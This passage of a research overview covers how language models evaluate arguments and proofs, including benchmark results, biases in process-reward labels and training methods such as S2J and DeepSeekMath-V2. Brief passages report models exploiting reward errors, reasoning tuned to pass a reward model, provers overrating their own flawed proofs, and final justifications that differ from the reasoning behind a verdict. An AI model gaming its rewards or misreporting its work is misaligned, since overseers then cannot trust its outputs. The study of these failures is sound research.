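Another weakness of the test is that a judge could do well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique. The models' critiques tend to be weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that telling them apart would not be difficult. Rewriting all the critiques in one style would help to rule this out. The raters couldn't see the source either, but they could often guess it. Emery Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest judge models, which may have moved some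 of those ratings towards the models' opinions.

### Scores since 2025

Those models are now old, and the dataset, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests, giving LMCA 60 per cent of the weight and the others 20 per cent each.

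One of the other tests, ACCoRD, needs no answer key because it checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should not rate two claims as more likely to both be true than either one is alone. Inconsistency shows that something is wrong with a model's reasoning, but a model can be consistent and still be mistaken. The remaining test, DTBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory that have agreed answers.

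According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so the best possible judge would score only about 85. In August 2026, the best models were well below that, although the researchers expect them to start approaching it by about August 2027. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the combined index, 73.6 out of 100, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, it would have needed at least about 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6.

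The models did much better when questions had agreed answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the DTBench questions right, so knowing the answers in a subject such as decision theory evidently doesn't make a model an excellent judge of arguments. The scores don't measure the gap between production and evaluation, because DTBench asks models to choose answers rather than write arguments, and LMCA covers many subjects besides decision theory. Cooper and colleagues have a way to test production with LMCA but have not yet added it to the index. One model writes a new critique, and another rates it after seeing expert ratings of existing critiques.

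Correlation also isn't affected by constant errors, so rating every critique 0.2 too high wouldn't lower a judge's score, even though its ratings would make weak objections look serious. Correlation and ranking loss are different measures, so comparing the new scores with GPT-5's ranking loss of 0.080 can't show how much models have improved since then.

Other researchers have begun to use the LMCA dataset. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to avoid large gambles and used LMCA to check whether the training had affected their conceptual reasoning, which stayed largely the same. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, included LMCA in its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

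### Everyday arguments

Models also struggle to judge ordinary arguments about public issues. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) brought together 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets and tested eleven models. Nine of the tasks concern the quality of arguments, such as choosing the better of two or deciding whether a claim needs revision. GPT-4.1 scored highest on these, with an F1 of 0.477. With the same prompts, which included a few examples, it scored 0.560 at recognising fallacies and other patterns of reasoning and 0.664 at tasks such as identifying which side an argument supports.

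The quality score is even weaker than it looks, because random guessing would average about 0.41 if all labels were equally common. Five of the nine tasks have two possible labels, three have three and one has six. Several models scored below 0.41, partly because some of them favoured positive labels such as "better".

Larger models gained less on argument quality than on the other kinds of judgement. Asking for a chain of thought, rather than giving only the instructions, raised the quality scores of nine of the eleven models by at most 0.075. This fits the results on philosophical critiques if writing some reasoning helps a little and a special reasoning mode adds hardly anything more.

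The datasets may explain some of the models' difficulty. Two of the ranking tasks use very short arguments rated by crowd workers, who may have had different standards or given their ratings little thought. Training on the task didn't remove the difficulty. When Ajjour and colleagues trained eight open models to rate arguments as low, medium or high in quality, the best F1 was 0.562, though these models are well behind current ones.

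GPT-4.1's score of 0.865 for generating arguments measures how similar its text was in meaning to a reference text. It can't be compared with an F1 score, so it doesn't show that the model produces arguments better than it judges them. When people rated counterarguments from four of the open models, the best model averaged only about 3.5 out of 5 for how well it argued and how well it opposed the original argument.

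### Defending a moral verdict

Another way to evaluate reasoning without an answer key is to question a model about its own argument. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. After a model gave its verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument the model had used, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. The model then defended its argument.

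Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored each defence using the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria for a good argument. The premises must be acceptable, be relevant to the conclusion, and together give adequate grounds for it. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism can both meet these criteria. A defence failed if the answer to any single question, or the defence as a whole, got the lowest mark on any criterion.

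Seven of the models failed between 1 and 13 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.3 failed 50.6 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8 per cent. Premises were almost always relevant and usually acceptable. Most failures concerned whether the premises gave adequate grounds, the hardest of the three criteria to meet.

The two judges agreed on 89.6 per cent of their decisions about whether a defence had failed. Only 18.2 per cent failed, so two judges who flagged that share at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Adjusting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65. People reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistake that both judges made would have gone uncorrected. The study shows that two models can apply the same criteria fairly consistently, but not that they apply them as an expert in ethics would.

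The argument that a model presents to users can also differ from the one it used to decide. Each model with readable reasoning used one type of argument before its verdict and another in its final justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Models defended the earlier reasoning slightly better than the final justification. This may be partly because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification.

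Failed defences were about as long as strong ones, but they contained more words such as "might" and "could". Under questioning, models tended to qualify their claims and seldom contradicted themselves. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't distinguish a model that is evading a question from one that is sensibly narrowing its claim in response to a good objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6's high failure rate could therefore reflect weak arguments or a greater tendency to concede points. Someone would have to judge whether the objections were good to find out which.

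## Why does training favour production, and what improves evaluation?

Outcome-based training rewards a model for reaching right answers but not for rejecting bad arguments for them. Several researchers think this is why reasoning models are weak at evaluation. The explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Training that rewards correct verdicts makes models better at evaluation, but much of it labels solutions by whether their final answers are correct. A model can therefore do well in this training and still accept solution B to the pens problem.

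### What a right answer rewards

In outcome-based training, a model never has to judge anyone else's solution. It may check its own steps, but a check raises the reward only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Suppose the model has written "12 − 4 = 8" and detects that nothing explains the 4. If it starts again and finds solution A, it earns the same reward, but if it makes a mistake the second time, it loses the reward. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for fixing a flaw that leaves the answer correct, and slightly discourages it from trying.

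Training has often rewarded models for repairing flaws that would make the answer wrong. A model uses this skill when it reads "4 × 2 = 8" and works out for itself where the 4 came from. The skill is useful for solving problems, but a grader that uses it may not notice that a step is missing.

Sun and colleagues attribute their results on VAIR to outcome-based training, but they leave testing this to future work. They compared finished models with one another, not the same model before and after training. They also suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve evaluation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models.

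Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, reach the same diagnosis in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They report that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. This doesn't show that the training caused the leniency, because the models might have been just as lenient without it.

### The same model before and after training

The closest thing to a direct test is in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The researchers trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models, using the same collection of mathematics problems. One copy earned rewards for solving the problems. The other earned them only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right. The models then judged solutions that a different model had written, with these accuracies:

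| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve barely changed the smallest model's judging, worsened the middle one's and improved the largest one's. The largest model gained nearly as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. These results show that production training doesn't guarantee better judging, but not that it generally harms it.

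Learning to judge also helped the models solve problems. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the copies trained only to judge solved 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 per cent for the copies trained to solve. In another experiment, the researchers gave versions of the largest model partial solutions with planted mistakes and asked them to continue. Training to judge made the model recover from the mistakes much more often, while training to solve helped only marginally.

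All of this concerns answer checking, because the labels depended only on whether the final answer was right. This training would have rewarded a model for accepting solution B. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to have a model grade VAIR solutions at intervals during outcome-based training.

Yu and colleagues also compared models before and after such training, but they examined the models' written reasoning, not their verdicts. For one measure, they gave a chain of thought to a second model to test whether the reasoning pointed unambiguously to one answer. This measure did not reliably improve after training, which supports part of the explanation because it suggests that rewarding answers doesn't ensure better arguments for them.

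### How the bias can reach process reward models

A process reward model can also have this bias, even though it learns from labels on individual steps. Hiring experts to label steps is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically, as *Math-Shepherd* (2023) proposed. A model, here called the solver, receives the problem and the solution up to a certain step, then completes the solution N times. If K of the completions reach the right answer, the step's label is K/N. According to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), this method is still widely used.

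Suppose a solution to the pens problem begins with "Each pen costs 2 pounds", which is wrong. A strong solver continues from there ten times. In nine of the continuations, it corrects the price to 2 pounds for three pens and answers 8. In the tenth, it uses the wrong price and answers 24. The wrong step therefore gets a label of 0.9.

For a step with label q, the process reward model predicts a score p, and training usually tries to minimise

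−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the model learns to give the wrong step a score of 0.9, well above the 0.5 a step needed to pass in the tests on VAIR.

Some developers use an even more generous rule, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls hard estimation. A step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, so the wrong step about the price would get a 1. A solver that repairs the mistake only a fifth of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in eight continuations (1 − 0.8⁸).

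These labels measure how well the solver can finish from a given point, which can help production. With *Math-Shepherd*'s step scores as rewards, the small model Mistral-7B improved from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH, and choosing among several solutions by their scores raised this to 43.5 per cent. But the solver can also finish well from a step that is incorrect.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared four open solvers' labels for the first mistake in a solution with the expert annotations in ProcessBench. Some labels were too early, mostly on problems the solver found hard, because it failed even from sound steps. Others were too late because the solver had repaired the real mistake. A more capable Qwen solver's late labels were concentrated on the problems it solved most reliably, so skill at production can make a solver's labels less accurate.

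Sun and colleagues speculate that this is especially likely when earlier steps are missing or shuffled. If solution A loses its first step, only "4 × 2 = 8" remains. That already contains the answer, so nearly every continuation will end in 8 and the label will be close to 1. The low scores of process reward models on VAIR fit this account, but Sun and colleagues did not test it by retraining any of the models with better labels.

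Ding and colleagues improved the labels by using problems that the solver usually gets right, adjusting for its ability, and softening the labels just before the first apparent mistake. This raised a process reward model's F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. To save computation, they didn't label the steps of solutions to these problems that reached the right answer, and treated every step as sound. This shortcut is reasonable for ordinary training data, because they had found few mistakes in such solutions, but it still teaches the model that a right answer means sound reasoning.

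Another remedy is to check labels from continuations against a judge model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that labels from continuations led to worse process reward models than labels from people or judge models. Its method keeps only the examples on which the continuations and a judge model agree. The two Qwen process reward models that did poorly on VAIR came from this work, so the filter doesn't remove the problem. Perhaps the judge model also tended to accept steps that lead to the right answer.

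### Rewards for judging answers

The most obvious way to improve judging is to reward correct verdicts. S2J ("solve to judge"), by Sun, Yu and colleagues, rewards solving and judging together. The model receives a question and two responses, writes its own solution, and then chooses the better response. It earns 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct choice. Some questions, such as requests for creative writing, have no right answer. For these, a separate reward model scores all three responses, and the model being trained earns the first 0.5 if its own response's score is closer to the better response's score than to the worse one's.

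The method targets a weakness that Sun, Yu and colleagues had found earlier, that models solve problems less well while judging than when asked only to solve them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs of responses and also tried each reward separately:

| Reward | Wrong verdicts on problems the model had solved | Accuracy at picking the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
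| Solving only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Judging only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

The second row is some of the best evidence for the training explanation, because rewarding production alone made the model a worse judge. But the setup was unusual. The model was rewarded for solving a problem in the middle of a judging task, regardless of its verdict, whereas ordinary outcome-based training involves no verdicts.

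In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point on y = f(x). Before S2J training, the model could find that f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. But when judging responses, it praised one that gave the point as (2, 2) and rejected the correct one. After the training, it solved the problem first and then identified the error in the wrong response.

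This training still mainly teaches answer checking. For factual questions, the researchers built pairs of responses, using a program to check that one final answer was right and the other wrong. A model can earn the full reward on such pairs by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers, a method S2J explicitly encourages. The training could even make a model more likely to accept solution B, since solving the pens problem first would confirm that 8 is right.

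In programming, checking results can reveal more about the method. If solution B were written as a program for any number of pens, it would subtract 4 from that number. The program would pass a test with 12 pens but fail one with 15, giving 11 pounds instead of the correct 10. A varied set of tests therefore catches many methods that work only by accident.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to judge programs without running them. Their study, *Aletheia*, is unrelated to Google DeepMind's agent of the same name. For each problem, the models were given two to five programs, only one of which passed every test, and were rewarded for picking that one. The labels came from running the programs on about 25 tests per problem. Wrong programs in the training data failed at least half of the tests, while those in a harder evaluation set passed 70 to 90 per cent.

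The most helpful part of training depended on the model's size. The smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved most when they learned from verdicts they generated during training rather than ones collected beforehand. Models with 14 billion parameters gained most from writing a chain of thought before the verdict. At that size, a method that used only verdicts collected beforehand performed nearly as well as the full method with about a fifth of the compute.

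These models learn to predict test outcomes, which is answer checking, although doing it well may require following the program's logic. The reward ignores the explanation, so a model can pick the right program for a bad reason. The labels also contain the tests' mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in such rewards, reports that tests accept some incorrect programs and that judge models can approve even empty responses. It finds that random errors mostly slow learning. A consistent error may do more damage, because a model can learn to exploit it.

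### Rewards for judging reasoning

Teaching a model to evaluate reasoning requires a training target that depends on the reasoning. Critique fine-tuning provides one by having the model imitate written critiques. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with answers of mixed quality. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and the researchers trained smaller models to reproduce that critique from the question and answer.

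A critique can object to a step even if the final answer is right, so this trains the model to evaluate reasoning, at least to the extent that GPT-4o's critiques are correct. The researchers read 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20 per cent, such as missed errors and objections to correct steps.

The results, however, mainly measure production. After learning to write critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved an average of 57.1 per cent of problems across six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 per cent after learning to imitate GPT-4o's answers. With shorter critiques it still reached 55.2 per cent, so the extra text doesn't explain most of the gain. The evidence for better judging is weaker. When Wang and colleagues had models critique and revise their own work, the models did worse than when they only answered. They missed real errors and objected to correct solutions.

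Developers can also include an evaluation of the reasoning in the reward for producing it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes training a model with a reward model that scores its reasoning against a rubric. With this training, "miracle steps", which are jumps to the right answer without valid reasoning, fell from 175 to 50. Another kind of step, which the researchers call "outcome irrelevance", rose from 67 to 118, and they attribute this to longer and more detailed solutions. The model in training learns to produce reasoning that passes the reward model's evaluation.

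DeepSeekMath-V2 is trained both to write proofs and to evaluate them. Shao and colleagues first had experts score model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to fundamentally flawed proofs. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and score it. The verifier's reward was 1 − |v − s|, where v was its score and s was the experts' score.

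Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 gets the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist, much as a grader might reject solution B for an arithmetic mistake that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to do the same, checking whether the problems in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed equally accurate. Those ratings also came from the meta-verifier, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

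The next stage trained a prover, which writes a proof and then assesses it. Before this training, a model that did both at once tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The prover's reward, provided it uses the right format, is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |v − s|)m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, v is the prover's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when m = 1, the highest possible rating. A false claim would normally get a lower rating.

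| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If a proof has a fatal flaw, the prover gets some reward for admitting it and none for claiming the proof is perfect. A good proof gets far more reward than an honest account of a bad one, so the prover does best by finding and fixing problems before it finishes.

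As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to detect, and the verifier needs new training examples. To label them, the system generates many analyses of each proof and checks whether the problems they report are real, the same division of work as in OSVerify. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the system labels the proof 1. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The risk is that the verifier misses a flaw in every analysis and is then trained to treat the flawed proof as sound.

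With this training and a lot of computation, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it generated 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then repeatedly revised the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the final proofs.

Of the methods described here, this one most plausibly trains a model to evaluate reasoning. A proof has no final answer for the verifier to compare, and the original labels came from experts who had read the arguments. The scoring also penalises omitted details, the kind of flaw that most models missed in VAIR. But the Putnam score measures how well the whole system produces proofs, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model evaluates them.

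### What formal proof checkers leave to judgement

Another approach is to have a separate program check the steps instead of the model. Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Developers can use such a checker to determine the reward in training, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaProof. A proof that reaches a true conclusion by an invalid step then gets no reward. This corrects the reward for production, but the model still gets no practice at judging arguments, because Lean does that for it.

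For example, the claim that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers much as the determinant is, but without the minus signs. The claim is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of such a claim, nobody has to rely on a model's judgment of the individual steps.

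People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. If the definition of a computation accidentally left out multiplication, the formal version of VP ≠ VNP would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The number system also matters. If 1 + 1 = 0, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute, and the claim that the permanent is hard to compute is false.

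Such mistakes are common when models translate mathematics into Lean. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its formal statements compiled, meaning Lean could read them without errors, but only about 57 to 62 per cent faithfully expressed the original claim.

The system already tries to catch these errors by having a model compare the original text with the formal statement and its definitions, looking for changes in the assumptions, the conclusion or the objects that the claim covers. A model is still doing the evaluating, but the text it checks is much shorter than the proof. An expert can also check the statement and definitions without reading the hundreds of steps that follow.

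Formalising a long argument can take a lot of work. Of 121 theoretical computer science problems in a collection that OpenAI released in October 2026, 22 had no complete verification in Lean. Chen and colleagues completed the verification of three of these, one of which required about a hundred auxiliary results. Their system breaks a theorem into smaller claims and must show in Lean that together they imply the theorem before it tries to prove them.

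A formal proof also certifies the theorem, but not necessarily the written argument it was based on. The system sometimes had to reconstruct arguments missing from the original proofs, and it could replace one construction with another that was easier to handle. In a simplified example, a proof requires a number at least as large as each of two non-negative numbers, A and B. The written proof uses the larger of the two, and the system uses A + B + 1. Both work, but a formal proof found this way doesn't show that the original was complete, so an examiner still has to read a student's written proof to judge whether it is sound.

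Many arguments depend on premises that no formal system can establish. Lean could confirm that the argument about Aunt Dahlia and Bertie is valid, but that check wouldn't show which premise contains a moral claim, and the critiques of the argument differ on this.
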